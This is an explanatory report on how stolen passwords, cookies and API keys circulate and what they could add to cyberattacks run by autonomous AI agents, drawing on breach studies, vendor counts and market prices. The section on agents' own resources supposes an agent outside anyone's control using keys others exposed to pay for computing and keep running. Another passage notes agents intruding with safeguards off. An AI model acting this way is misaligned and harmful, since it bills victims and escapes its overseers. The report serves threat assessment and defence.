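# Leaked credentials and autonomous AI agents: what stolen logins add to AI-driven cyberattacks

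## How logins leak and why it matters for AI agents

A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system. Passwords are the most familiar kind, but a browser that keeps someone logged in to their email also holds a credential, and so does a program that copies files to a company's cloud storage every night. The system usually has no way to check who is presenting a credential, so a stolen one works for a thief much as it does for its owner until someone cancels it.

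Criminals were trading credentials long before AI agents existed. Thomas, Li and colleagues collected 1.9 billion usernames and passwords leaked from online services for *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, a 2017 study from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, and stressed that this was only a sample. They focused mainly on the risk to the owner's email account, because a thief who controls it can reset the owner's passwords on other services.

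### Readable passwords and hashes

A well-run service stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that turns text of any length into a string of fixed length, and that nobody can feasibly reverse. When a user logs in, the service hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the database therefore gets hashes, which don't work as passwords on the login page.

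A thief can still defeat a hash by guessing. They hash a long list of likely passwords on their own machine, where no login page counts the failures, and look for matches. Services can slow this down in two main ways. One is to mix a salt, a value that differs for each account and is stored beside the hash, into each password before hashing it. The thief then has to attack every account separately instead of testing one guess against all of them. The other is to choose a deliberately slow hashing scheme, so that every guess takes longer. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the rules that the US standards agency NIST sets for government logins, requires a salt of at least 32 bits and calls for each guess to take as much computation as the service can handle. It also recommends a further step that uses a secret key stored apart from the database, which makes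 guessing impractical as long as the key stays secret.

Many services have fallen short of this. In the collection that Thomas and colleagues assembled, 76% of the passwords were eventually readable. Some of the largest sets of records were already in plain text when the team obtained them, either because the service had stored them that way or because an earlier thief had cracked them. The team then used a dictionary of 3.4 billion entries to reverse 35.8% of the hashes. It recovered nothing from Tumblr or Dropbox, whose hashes were salted, because the leaked copies didn't include the salts. Plain-text storage and cracking explain why so much of what circulates is plain text, but the figures are a poor guide to how services store passwords now, since many of these leaks supposedly date from 2012 to 2014.

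### Four routes by which credentials leak

Breaches leak more logins than any other route. In a breach, an intruder copies the account records of a whole service at once. Once those records circulate, they are called a breach dump. Collectors later merge many dumps into a compilation, a single file that can hold hundreds of millions or billions of entries, usually with many duplicates.

A breach at one service often exposes accounts at another. On 30 September 2019, security staff at the University of Chicago noticed suspicious activity on more than 100 accounts. *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University* (Nisenoff, Golla and Ur, 2023) reports that every affected user had the same password on Chegg, a homework-help company with 40 million subscribers whose breach had become public a few weeks earlier. Chegg had hashed its passwords with an outdated function and no salt. Trying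 usernames and passwords leaked from one service on another, as the intruders did here, is called credential stuffing. An attacker needs a list of leaked logins and a simple program to try them.

Phishing bypasses the service's database. The victim follows a link, usually in an email, to a fake login page and types in the password. The thief receives it in readable form, no matter how carefully the real service hashes its passwords.

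An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and other data from an infected computer. The data taken from one machine is called an infostealer log, and it can hold logins for many services as well as bookmarks and browsing history. Criminals offer infostealers to one another as a service, according to *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), an assessment by the EU police agency Europol. In 2024, an international police operation took down two infostealers that had targeted millions of victims. A long, unusual password doesn't protect against infostealers, because the malware copies it from the user's own computer.

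Owners sometimes publish their credentials by accident. Software logs in to other software with machine credentials. The most common is the API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to, say, a cloud provider or a payment company. Developers are supposed to keep these keys out of their code, but many paste them in because it is convenient. The key leaks when the code becomes public, or when a website's build process copies the key into a file that every visitor's browser downloads. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers found one of Uber's Amazon cloud keys in public code in 2016 and used it to reach private data on 57 million people. Attackers can find keys like this without special access, by patiently reading what is already on the open web.

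Breaches expose the most logins, but their passwords are the least likely to be current. Thomas and colleagues counted 12.4 million potential victims of phishing and 788,000 of keyloggers, the forerunners of today's infostealers, compared with 1.9 billion breached logins. When they checked the passwords against Google accounts, only 7% of the breach victims had their current Google password exposed, compared with 12% of the keylogger victims and 25% of the phishing victims. That was one email provider nearly ten years ago, and the balance between the routes may well have changed since. The basic reason for the gap still applies, though. A phished password is one the victim was using that day, while a breached one may be years old and belongs to some other service.

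### Why a cookie or a key can be worth more than a password

A password alone gives access to fewer accounts than it used to, because many services now use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which also asks for a different kind of proof, such as a code from the user's phone. The University of Chicago introduced MFA for current staff and students, so a correctly guessed password is no longer enough to get into their accounts.

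A thief can get past a login that requires two proofs by stealing a session cookie. Once the user has supplied both proofs, the service issues a random secret, which the browser stores as a small file and sends back with every click so that the user stays logged in. The service treats the cookie as evidence that the login has already happened, so anyone who copies it can use the account without supplying either proof. The service decides how long the login lasts. For government services that require two proofs, Temoshok and colleagues recommend a fresh login at least every 24 hours, and after an hour without activity. Ordinary web services are often laxer, and Europol notes that cookies tend to stay valid for an extended period even when nobody is using the site. Access tokens, which let one application act on a user's behalf inside another, can also remain valid long after the user has left.

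Machine credentials usually don't require a second proof of identity, because no person is there to answer a prompt on a phone. Having the key tends to be enough, and it may open a company's whole cloud account, while a password would open one person's mailbox. Demir and colleagues found keys that had been on public web pages for months or years.

A stolen password is sometimes more useful to an attacker than a stolen cookie or key. A cookie should stop working when the user logs out, whereas a reused password can work for years. Some keys are safe to publish by design because they don't give access to anything important.

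### From a working login to an intrusion

An intruder who wants to steal a company's data or hold the company to ransom can use a working login to first get into its systems, a step called initial access. The intruder then has the longer job of working out what the account can reach, moving from there to other machines, and finding something worth taking.

Criminals have divided this work among themselves. An initial access broker breaks in, or acquires a login that works, and sells the access. Europol saw offers ranging from logins for remote-access services to back doors already installed in a company's network. The buyers include lower-ranking members of ransomware groups. Sellers may sell the same access more than once, so several gangs can end up attacking one victim. Europol also thinks it likely that some criminals only extract and analyse the contents of infostealer logs for others,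 which suggests that raw stolen data is hard to use.

AI agents could do much of this work. An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through software tools over many steps. It runs a command, reads the result, and decides what to try next. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that by late 2026 agents could carry out a multi-step intrusion in a simulated company network without human help, at least with their safeguards switched off.

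Simple automated programs were abusing stolen logins years before AI agents could. The University of Chicago's records cover eight years, all from before such agents existed, and on 29 separate days the staff saw suspicious activity on ten or more accounts whose passwords the researchers later managed to guess. The combination of billions of stolen logins and agents that can use them therefore doesn't by itself show that the danger has multiplied. That depends on what agents gain from stolen logins that the simpler programs did not.

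Uplift usually means how much more an attacker achieves, or how much less money or effort an attack takes, when the attacker has a particular resource than when it doesn't. Two comparisons are easy to confuse. Comparing an agent that has stolen logins with the same agent without them measures what the logins add. To measure what the agent adds, the comparison is instead with a conventional credential-stuffing program given the same logins. Stolen logins can help an agent a lot even if the agent does little better with them than the older program. Gains could appear in three places, and the two comparisons give different results in each.

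### Entry without a software flaw

A valid login lets an intruder in without having to find a weakness in the target's software or trick one of its staff, and no software update will shut the intruder out. This matters most to a weak agent that could do damage inside a network but can't find its own way in. Agents depend less on leaked passwords as they get better at discovering flaws, although even a very capable agent would presumably use a leaked password if that was quicker.

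Credential-stuffing programs never needed a software flaw either, so getting in this way is not new. But those programs could only check whether a password worked, and a person then had to take over the account. An agent can use the same account as a foothold, meaning access to one machine or account inside the target's network, and continue from there. If stolen logins do give agents something they didn't give earlier programs, much of it probably comes after the login.

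### Lower cost per victim

A simple profit formula helps show which costs an AI agent could change. Suppose a criminal holds N stolen logins, of which a fraction p still work, and checking each login costs c. Each working account brings in v on average, but finding out what is in it and turning that into money takes labour costing h. The profit is then N × [p(v − h) − c].

Credential-stuffing programs have already pushed c, the cost of checking a login, close to zero, but they have done very little to reduce h, the cost of exploiting an account once the login works. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hijackers searched their victims' old email for financial records, which is slow work for a person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an average account yields €20 and searching it takes an hour of someone's time, which costs €30. A criminal would lose money on these accounts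 even if checking logins were free. If an agent could do the reading for €1 and one login in a hundred worked, the whole list would be profitable as long as checking cost less than €0.19 per login. The people newly at risk would be those whose accounts were previously not worth a criminal's time.

Some evidence suggests that criminals' effort has limited the number of break-ins. In 60.7% of the apparent break-ins at the University of Chicago, attackers had the easiest kind of match: a leak listed the victim's exact university email address next to the password they used at the university, in readable form. With more patient matching, Nisenoff and colleagues found many other accounts that looked just as vulnerable but that nobody seemed to have touched. One reading is that attackers took only the easiest accounts. Other readings are possible, since the university's staff may have missed some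 break-ins, and the researchers did their matching with ordinary software that attackers could also have written.

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes AI tools as lowering the barrier to entry for cybercrime and letting criminals run larger operations with less direct involvement. This is investigators' judgment about cybercrime as a whole, and it includes no figure for stolen logins.

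### Resources for the agent itself

Some credentials are useful to an agent regardless of what is in the victim's files. The working keys that Demir and colleagues found on public web pages included ones for cloud computing, payments, bulk messaging and AI services. An agent needs computing power and an AI model, and it may also need money or a way to send messages. A stolen key can supply any of these at the victim's expense. Such keys were of little use to a credential-stuffing program, which ran on its owner's machine and would not have become more capable with more computing power.

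The value of a stolen key depends on who, if anyone, controls the agent. A criminal running an agent can rent computing legitimately, so a stolen key saves them money and perhaps keeps their name off the bill. An agent outside anyone's control would have no bank card or account in its own name, so keys that other people had left exposed might be its main way to keep running.

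## How much stolen data circulates, and what it costs

An AI agent that doesn't steal credentials itself depends on those that other people have stolen and passed on. Published totals for these stolen credentials range from under 200 million to nearly 28 billion, mainly because researchers and companies count different things.

### Counts from 2017 to 2026

Thomas and colleagues collected 1.9 billion breached logins between March 2016 and March 2017. By the end of 2017, a criminal could hold a comparable number in a single file. *Over 1.4 Billion Clear Text Login Credentials Found in Single Database* (Goldman, 2017) describes a 41-gigabyte compilation of readable logins from 252 breaches. Searching it took about a second, and someone had added new data only days before researchers found the file.

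Most of the newer counts come from security vendors, which watch criminal forums and sell warnings about what they find. KELA counted 2.86 billion stolen credentials in 2025, according to its *Cybercrime Hits Record Scale with 2.86 Billion Credentials Stolen in 2025* (2026). Flashpoint counted 3.3 billion from 11.1 million infected machines in the same year, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*. Constella Intelligence's *2026 Identity Breach Report* (2026) gives a figure of 27.9 billion records, about ten times KELA's.

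Vendors can see parts of the criminal trade that few academics reach, but reporting large numbers is also good for their business. In KELA's announcement, its chief executive warns that organisations without "AI-powered solutions" are leaving the door open to attackers, and KELA sells such a product.

Data from Have I Been Pwned, a free website where people can check whether their email address has appeared in a leak, can be used to cross-check estimates of how much stolen data circulates. Troy Hunt, who runs the site, publishes how he processes large collections. In October 2025 the site added 183 million email addresses from infostealer logs, according to Hunt's *Inside the Synthient Threat Data*. In November it added 1.96 billion email addresses and 1.3 billion passwords from credential-stuffing lists. In *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed*, Hunt calls this the largest collection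 the site has handled.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Total | Security vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Found March 2016 to March 2017 | Usernames and passwords from breaches | 1.9 billion | No |
| KELA | 2025 | Passwords, cookies and tokens from lists, breaches and markets | 2.86 billion | Yes |
| Help Net Security, citing Flashpoint | 2025 | Credentials, cookies, tokens and personal records from infected machines | 3.3 billion | Yes |
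| Constella Intelligence | 2025 | Records from 567,061 breaches | 27.9 billion | Yes |
| Hunt | Added October 2025 | Different email addresses in infostealer logs | 183 million | No |
| Hunt | Added November 2025 | Different email addresses in credential-stuffing lists | 1.96 billion | No |

### Why the totals disagree

KELA's 2.86 billion and Flashpoint's 3.3 billion count different things. KELA's total mixes login lists, breached email collections and offers on criminal markets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Track 2.9 Billion Compromised Credentials* (2026) reports that at least 347 million of these credentials came from infostealers on about 3.9 million machines. That is 12% of KELA's total and about a tenth of what Flashpoint attributes to infostealers. KELA acknowledges that the credentials may not have been valid.

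Flashpoint counted nearly three times as many infected machines as KELA, and more than three times as many items on each one (about 300, compared with 89). The number of items depends heavily on what counts as an item. In *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, Campobasso and Allodi (2020) examined a criminal market that sold the contents of infected computers. The average computer came with stolen data for 31 online services and more than 1,700 cookies, so one infection could be counted as one victim, 31 logins or more than 1,700 credentials. Both vendors include cookies, but a difference in which ones they count could explain much of the gap in items per machine.

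Growth rates are even less reliable. Security Management's *1.8 Billion Credentials Stolen in the First Half of 2025* reports Flashpoint's estimate that the number had risen by 800%. But Flashpoint's total for the whole year leaves only about 1.5 billion for the second half, which should have been much bigger than the first if theft had been growing at anything like that rate. IT Europa's *Leaked credentials surge 160% as 2025 sees record-breaking data breach* (2025) reports that another vendor, Check Point, put the rise in leaked credentials in 2025 at 160%. A vendor that starts watching more forums will find more logins even if criminals steal no more than before.

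KELA saw infections of Apple computers grow more than 70-fold, from fewer than 1,000 in 2024 to more than 70,000 in 2025. Even so, 70,000 is less than 2% of the infected machines KELA counted, although Infosecurity Magazine credits the jump with boosting the overall numbers.

People also introduce errors when they copy figures. Campobasso and Allodi cite the Google and Berkeley study by Thomas and colleagues as the source for the figure of 1.9 billion phished credentials sold in a single year. Thomas and colleagues attributed those credentials to breaches, and their count of potential phishing victims was about 150 times smaller.

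### From 23 billion rows to 16.4 million new addresses

The largest figures in the news are usually counts of lines in a file. In 2025 IT Europa reported that 16 billion login records had appeared online that June, and repeated the label "G.O.A.T. of all data breaches". Sixteen billion is about two for every person alive, so it can't be the number of victims.

Hunt received an even larger collection that year from Synthient, a small threat-intelligence company run by an American college student, who had gathered what criminals were posting on forums and social media. The files took up 3.5 terabytes and contained 23 billion rows, but that number shrank considerably when Hunt examined them.

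The rows came from infostealer logs and credential-stuffing lists. After Hunt removed duplicates, the logs contained 183 million different email addresses and the lists contained 1.96 billion. Some addresses appear in both, so the collection covers at most 2.14 billion, or one address for roughly every eleven rows. Each row from an infostealer log contains a website, an email address and a password. Someone with saved logins for 40 websites accounts for 40 rows, plus another 40 each time a criminal reposts the log and a collector picks it up again.

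Hunt then checked how much of the infostealer data was new. Have I Been Pwned already had 92% of a sample of 94,000 addresses, mostly from one earlier collection of infostealer logs. It already had 91% of the full 183 million, and the remaining 16.4 million had never appeared in any leak known to the site.

Some news outlets nevertheless presented the infostealer data as a breach of Gmail. Hunt calls those headlines completely false. Malware took the passwords from people's own computers, so a Gmail address in the data doesn't mean that anyone broke into Google. Gmail is the largest of the 32 million email domains in the credential-stuffing lists, with a fifth of the addresses.

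More than 9% of the data may have been worth something to a criminal, because an address that Hunt already knew could have turned up with a new password. In the credential-stuffing lists, 625 million of the 1.3 billion passwords, or 48%, were new to the site.

A password that Hunt hasn't seen before may still be old. He asked a handful of subscribers about the entries next to their addresses. One found a password he was still using, an older one with two exclamation marks added. Several hadn't used theirs for about ten years, including a woman whose password the site had never seen before. Other entries looked wrong. Next to his own old address, Hunt recognised one terrible password from long ago but none of the others, one of which was the IP address of a computer in Perth. Another subscriber apparently recognised neither of the two passwords listed. The replies are too few to estimate the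 percentage of each kind of entry, but they show that the data mixes current, obsolete and spurious passwords.

The credential-stuffing lists included 2.9 million of the 5.9 million people who had signed up for Hunt's alerts, which is the closest he comes to counting people. People may sign up because they have already been through a breach, in which case the share in the general population would be lower. Even so, exposure is common enough that finding an address in such a list is only weak evidence that its owner is in danger.

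### Whose computers the logs come from

Infostealer logs are a better unit than rows because each log comes from one infection. In *Tracking What Works*, Ruellan (2026) puts the number of logs shared on criminal platforms over the past five years at more than 110 million. Ruellan works for Flare, another vendor, and reposted logs could also inflate this total.

The study examined 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025 to see how victims came to install the malware. Ten products accounted for about a third of the infections. They included Adobe and Microsoft software, which victims often tried to get without paying, and games such as Grand Theft Auto and Roblox, for which they wanted cheats. Many of the infected machines must therefore be home computers, and some probably belong to children.

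A home computer can still give attackers access to a company if someone has used it for work. KELA says that business cloud and authentication services made up more than 30% of the data it found in 2025, which is surprisingly high when so much of the supply comes from gamers. But KELA's total also covers breaches and other sources, and KELA doesn't say in its announcement which services this category includes.

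### What buyers pay for

Two studies of the same Russian market, which Campobasso and Allodi call by a pseudonym, describe its prices in unusual detail. New customers needed an invitation. The market sold user profiles, each containing the saved logins and cookies from one infected computer and details of its browser.

The browser details help a thief get past risk-based authentication. Services that use it compare each login with the owner's usual device, location and habits, and ask for a second proof of identity only if something looks unusual. A thief who can imitate the owner's browser may need only the password. The seller also kept updating many of the profiles from computers that were still infected, so if a victim only changed a password, the seller might have obtained the new one too.

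In early 2020 the market offered about 262,000 profiles, at prices from $0.70 to $96. Half cost $5 or less. In a comparison of about 7,000 profiles, a login for a cryptocurrency service added about $10 to the price, one for a payment service about $6, and one for social media less than $2, other things being equal. Each additional service of any kind added $0.10. These and a few other features, such as the wealth of the victim's country, explained 79% of the variation in price.

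Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, returned to the market for 161 days in 2021 to measure actual sales, which list prices don't show. The market removed a profile from its listings after a sale, so the researchers tracked a sample of listings to see which disappeared for good. They estimate that the market advertised about 97,655 profiles in that time and sold between 20,000 and 28,000, for a total of $540,000 to $715,000.

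New profiles in 2021 cost between $1 and $350 and averaged $21, compared with about $8 in the earlier study. Prices had been rising, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the 2020 figure includes older profiles that hadn't sold.

Buyers wanted fresh data from rich countries. More than half of the observed sales came within a day of listing, and after six days a profile had almost no chance of selling. North American profiles made up 12% of the supply but 35% of the sales, while European profiles made up 62% of the supply and 44% of the sales.

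The number and type of logins in a profile had little influence on whether it sold, even though they largely determined its price. Campobasso and Allodi suggest that most profiles contained enough logins for a buyer's purposes. The price may also have already reflected the value of the logins, so that a profile with many was no better a bargain than one with few. The browser and its cookies mattered more, accounting for about 40% of the variation in purchases that the researchers' model explained. But the model explained only 28% of the total variation, so much about the buyers' choices remains unclear.

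By these estimates, 70% to 80% of the profiles went unsold during the study. When supply dropped in April 2021, buyers didn't turn to the unsold profiles, and the share of all profiles that sold fell from about 25% to 12% over the month. Evidently, these criminals were not limited by a shortage of stolen data. If they were limited by the labour of exploiting each victim, agents could make many of the unsold profiles worth buying. But some profiles may have gone unsold because they were bad. About 12% of those in the 2020 study had no browser data and were useless for impersonation. The researchers couldn't test the rest because, for ethical reasons, they bought none.

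In 2021, a buyer paid $21 for a profile with about 20 logins, or roughly a dollar per login. In the invented example, where an account yields €20 and costs an agent €1 to search, a criminal with a free list could make money even if only one login in a hundred worked. If each login cost €1, more than one in nineteen would have to work. Buyers presumably expected a much higher share to work when the logins came from a computer infected the same day.

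### What criminals give away

Much of the stolen data is free. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on a messaging app, examined 71 automated accounts that distributed stolen credentials for 64 channels. Of these, 31 mainly processed payments. Another 34 required users to join other channels, usually three or more, to get the data. Those channels always dealt in stolen credentials too, so the giveaways work at least partly as advertising.

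The security vendor Kaspersky found that in 2025 criminals were openly sharing, for free, credentials for more than a million online accounts at the world's 100 largest banks, according to Business Cafe's *Over a million banking accounts compromised*. Some of those logins may be worthless because other criminals have already used them or because the bank asks for a second proof of identity. Other free data keeps its value, since 74% of the stolen payment cards that Kaspersky found published in 2025 were still valid in March 2026.

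Paid data seems to have become cheaper since the studies of 2020 and 2021. *From Stealers to Systems*, by Boyton and Sancho of the security vendor Trend Micro, describes a market with so many logs for sale that prices are falling, though it gives no figures. They think MFA has reduced the value of passwords in particular, and that sellers now compete on how recent their data is and whether it includes cookies that still work. An attacker with no money can therefore get plenty of old passwords that many other criminals also have, but would still have to pay for fresh, exclusive access.

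### What the takedowns changed

Police have tried to cut off the supply of stolen data by going after infostealers. In October 2024 the Dutch police, the FBI and Europol moved against RedLine, which had dominated the market for years. Boyton and Sancho found that overall activity didn't fall, because criminals switched to other infostealers, of which Lumma became the most popular.

Authorities next targeted Lumma, in May 2025, seizing more than 2,000 of its internet domains and wiping its central servers. According to Boyton and Sancho, its operators rebuilt their systems and were back at their usual pace within days, though they lost customers, many of them to competitors such as Rhadamanthys and Vidar. The two researchers were also tracking a scheme that gave recruits most of the proceeds for spreading infostealers. It had more than 150 users and gathered over 30,000 logs in six months.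 After the police action, its organisers replaced Lumma with Rhadamanthys and carried on.

The operation against Rhadamanthys in November 2025 seems to have done more lasting damage. The authorities seized domains and also suggested that the operator had been keeping the most valuable logs instead of passing them to customers. Boyton and Sancho believe that the resulting distrust helped prevent a quick recovery like Lumma's. Criminals still had alternatives, and by January 2026 Vidar was the most widely used infostealer, according to Flashpoint.

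Flashpoint's totals suggest that the takedowns reduced the supply modestly, if at all. Its implied count for the second half of 2025, after the action against Lumma, is about a sixth lower than its count for the first half. This decline may not be real, since the company could have revised its earlier count and stolen data can take months to surface. Lumma still infected more machines than any other infostealer over the whole year, and Rhadamanthys ranked third.

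A takedown also doesn't remove the copies that criminals already hold. If a takedown does succeed, fresh data, such as session cookies that still work, should become scarce first. The big totals might hardly change, because they include so much old material.

### Stolen and resold access to AI models

Logins and keys for AI services leak in the same ways as other credentials, and a thief can use them to run a model at the owner's expense.

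KELA warns that employees are entering confidential data and credentials into AI tools their employers haven't approved. If a tool keeps a chat history, a thief who gets into an employee's account could find that data and more logins there.

Attackers are already buying AI access illicitly. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. According to the agency, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were combining widely available software for running such agents with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An open model is one that anyone can download and run. The resellers sell access to models that run on a provider's own computers.

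The NCSC drew on incidents that organisations in several sectors reported, which makes this stronger evidence than offers on a criminal forum. But it doesn't show how much of the resold access comes from stolen credentials. Resellers could be using stolen keys, opening accounts with false names or stolen payment cards, or reselling paid access against the provider's rules. The agency's statement, as Martin reports it, also includes no prices or volumes.

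Buying access from a reseller can save an attacker money, and the provider sees the reseller's account instead of the attacker's. But unlike a list of old passwords, a stolen key runs up a bill when it is used heavily, so the owner has a good chance of noticing and cancelling the key. An attacker who loses access can switch to an open model, which no provider can cut off. Stolen access therefore matters most for attacks that the best commercial models can carry out but open models cannot.

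## How often a leaked password still opens an account

A list of two billion leaked logins is of little use to attackers if nobody uses the passwords any more. Researchers therefore measure two rates. The reuse rate is the share of people who use the same password on more than one service, or the share of passwords that appear on more than one service. The validity rate is the share of leaked credentials that still open an account. Published figures for these and similar percentages range from less than 0.1% to more than 75%, largely because researchers and companies use different denominators.

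### How many people reuse passwords

One way to measure reuse is to find the same email address in two leaks and compare the passwords. Wang, Jan and colleagues did this in *The Next Domino to Fall*, using leaks from 107 services between 2008 and 2016. They found 28.8 million people in at least two of the leaks, with 61.5 million readable passwords between them. Of these people, 38% had used exactly the same password on two services, and another 14% had only used slightly changed versions of a password, for a total of 52%.

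The 38% figure probably underestimates how many people reuse a password somewhere, because 88% of the people in the data had only two known passwords. An earlier version of the study, *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service* (Wang, Jan and colleagues, 2017), found reuse among 34.6% of people with two known passwords, 63.4% of those with three and 78.8% of those with four. The rate was lower among the few people with more than four.

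Thomas and colleagues got a much lower figure from similar material. They used the seven largest leaks that were fully readable and whose origin they were sure of. Of the 22 million email addresses that appeared in more than one of these leaks, 17.0% had the same password in at least two. They needed to be sure of the origin because criminals repost leaks under different names, and two copies of one leak look like password reuse. Wang and colleagues also checked for duplicates, but seven of their datasets came from unknown services.

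Their most worrying result is that when one of a person's two passwords was for an email account, the two were identical 60.4% of the time, compared with 34.3% for all pairs. The 60.4% figure may be too high, because the email passwords came from supposed leaks of Gmail, Mail.ru and Yandex. Google never confirmed the Gmail leak, and it may have come from phishing, as Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) note in *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks*. If the people who published these lists copied some entries from other services' leaks, those passwords would match even if nobody had reused them.

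### How many leaked passwords are current

A password that appears in two old leaks may no longer work on either account. A company that runs the accounts can check, and Google did so for the 2017 study by Thomas and colleagues. Of the 751 million Google accounts whose owners appeared in breaches at other companies, the leaked password was the current password for 51.8 million, or 6.9%.

Google had already reset some passwords after earlier leaks, so the rate could be higher at a company that doesn't do this. When a leak gave a username without an email address, the team also had to guess which account belonged to whom, and every wrong guess lowered the rate. Counting only people whose leaked passwords the team could read raises the rate to 7.5%.

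The match rate for phishing victims was 24.8% across 2.3 million accounts, which may seem low for passwords that people had just typed in. Many victims had probably entered a password for another service that uses an email address as the username. Some entries were also junk, since 5% of the Gmail addresses typed into phishing pages didn't exist. Passwords stolen in the first half of the year matched about as often as those stolen in the second, so age doesn't explain the low rate.

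The 11.9% figure for keyloggers comes from only 1,616 accounts and is a poor estimate of the rate for infostealers. The researchers didn't know which service each stolen password was for. Infostealer logs record this, so a buyer can try each password on the right service. The share that works should be much higher than 11.9%, at least while the log is recent.

In February 2019 Google released Password Checkup, a browser extension that warned people when they logged in with a username and password from a known leak. It gained 650,000 users in 20 days (*Password Checkup: from 0 to 650,000 users in 20 days*). In its first month it checked 21 million logins and found that 1.5% used a leaked username and password.

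In the same data, exposed logins look much more common when counted per user. The extension found about 317,000 exposed logins among 668,000 users, so up to 47% of users could have had one. The 1.5% figure is also a low estimate, because the extension counted an exposed login once but a safe one every time it was used, and because people who install a security tool are probably more careful than most.

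Most of the exposed logins were for accounts of less interest to a thief. The share of logins exposed was 6.3% on popular entertainment sites, compared with 0.5% for email and messaging, 0.3% for finance and 0.2% for government. An attacker's working passwords may therefore open many more streaming accounts than bank accounts.

### Twenty years of passwords at one university

The University of Chicago doesn't let people return to an old password, so it has kept a hash of every password since 2002. This let Nisenoff and colleagues check leaked passwords against both past and current ones. They searched more than 450 breaches and 12 compilations for entries matching about 228,000 usernames. University staff then compared the candidate passwords with the stored hashes.

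In the most widely quoted result, the team guessed a password for 32.0% of the accounts whose university email address appeared in a leak. This figure counts any password the person had used since 2002, including ones they had stopped using long ago. It also counts slightly changed versions of leaked passwords, and the team could make hundreds or thousands of guesses per account without locking anyone out.

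The same data gives percentages far below 32% when success is defined differently. The team also looked for leaks in which only the username matched, such as the same name at a Gmail address, and many of these entries belonged to strangers. Across all 157,000 accounts with any kind of match, the team guessed a past or current password for 6.5% and the current password for 2.3%, or 3,618 accounts. It had collected 3.1 million leaked passwords, so it found about one current password for every 860 collected, or 0.12%.

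Of the 3,618 accounts with a guessable current password, 97% belonged to alumni or to people with no remaining affiliation. Only 83 belonged to current students, employees or faculty, who also have to use MFA. A break-in to an alumni account can still hurt its owner by exposing tax and academic records, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to get into the university's own systems. An employer that closes accounts when people leave would have fewer forgotten accounts like these.

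### Cloudflare's much higher figures

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, reports percentages many times larger. *Password reuse is rampant*, by Radwan and Zejnilovic, analysed logins to websites on Cloudflare's free plan from September to November 2024. It found leaked passwords in 41% of successful logins by people and in 52% of all login requests, including those from automated programs.

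Cloudflare's 41% is far higher than the 1.5% that Google's extension found, though both describe ordinary people logging in. This is probably mainly because Cloudflare seems to have looked up only the password, while Google looked up the username and password together. Someone whose password is "123456" counts toward Cloudflare's figure even if their own login has never leaked, because the same password has leaked from other people's accounts. That person is at risk from attackers who try common passwords, but not from those who look for logins in a breach dump. Cloudflare also checked against over 15 billion records, compared with Google's 4 billion, and counted every login, so someone who logged in daily could be counted about 90 times.

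Cloudflare also seems to have counted many failed logins as successes. It counted a login as successful if the website returned the standard code for a page that loaded normally, but many websites send the same code with a wrong-password message, as WordPress does by default. Radwan and Zejnilovic report that 76% of attempts with leaked passwords on WordPress sites succeeded, and that bots made almost half of the successful ones. If criminals' lists worked anywhere near that often, almost every other measurement would have to be badly wrong.

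A 2026 Cloudflare report gives two newer figures. Compromised credentials were used in 46% of login attempts by people, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found*, and in 63% of all logins over three months, according to heise's *Cyber Attacks in 2026*. The 46% can't be compared directly with the earlier 41%, which covered only successful logins. The 63% is more comparable to the earlier 52%, but it would also rise if Cloudflare added more leaks to its database or bots became more active. Since bots made 94% of the attempts, the 63% mostly measures what attackers are trying.

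### What a million leaked logins would open

When criminals try logins stolen from one website on another, typically 0.1% to 2% of them work, according to the *2017 Credential Spill Report* (2017). Shape Security, which protects the login pages of large banks, retailers and airlines, estimated this range for the report from its customers' traffic. *How successful are attacks that take advantage of password reuse* (2017), a page that quotes the report, calculates that a million leaked logins would open between 1,000 and 20,000 accounts on a different site.

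These rates are lower than Google's 6.9% mainly because most people on a list have no account at the site being attacked, whereas Google counted only people who had one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of the people on a list are customers of a shop and that 7% of those use the leaked password there. The attacker would get into an account with 0.7% of the logins, or 7,000 out of a million, and could then try the same list at another shop.

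The range also shows which kinds of stolen data would be worth buying. In the earlier invented example, an agent made €19 from each working account after its own costs. A million logins would bring in between €19,000 and €380,000, so the attacker could spend between 2 and 38 cents per login on buying and checking them. Old logins would be worth using if they were free or very cheap, but not at the dollar or so per login that buyers paid for freshly stolen profiles in 2021.

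Shape's range is almost ten years old, and the company sells protection against the attacks it was measuring. Its later figures don't fit the range. In a 2018 press release, *2.3 Billion Account Credentials Compromised from 51 Organizations in 2017*, Shape estimated that 0.05% of malicious login attempts succeeded, half its earlier minimum. The same release gives a success rate of "up to" 3%. At these rates, a million stolen logins would open between 500 and 30,000 accounts, but this assumes one attempt per login, and attackers may try the same login several times.

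The release's cost estimates are even harder to believe. Shape estimated 116,106 successful takeovers a day at an average loss of $400, which comes to about $17 billion a year, but it put the annual cost to US businesses at just over $5 billion. Losses in other countries might explain the gap, but these look like rough estimates that nobody had compared with each other.

The University of Chicago data provides a rough check from outside the industry, with one current password for every 860 leaked ones, close to the bottom of Shape's range. But the researchers had discarded every entry that didn't match a university username, so an attacker trying a whole unsorted list would succeed far less often. They also made many guesses from each leaked password, which has the opposite effect on the figure.

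Cloudflare's figures are newer than Shape's but can't replace them, because all but one measure how many logins contain a leaked password, while Shape estimated how many leaked logins work. The exception, Cloudflare's 76% for WordPress, does measure how many work, but it is the figure most likely to be wrong.

### The figures side by side

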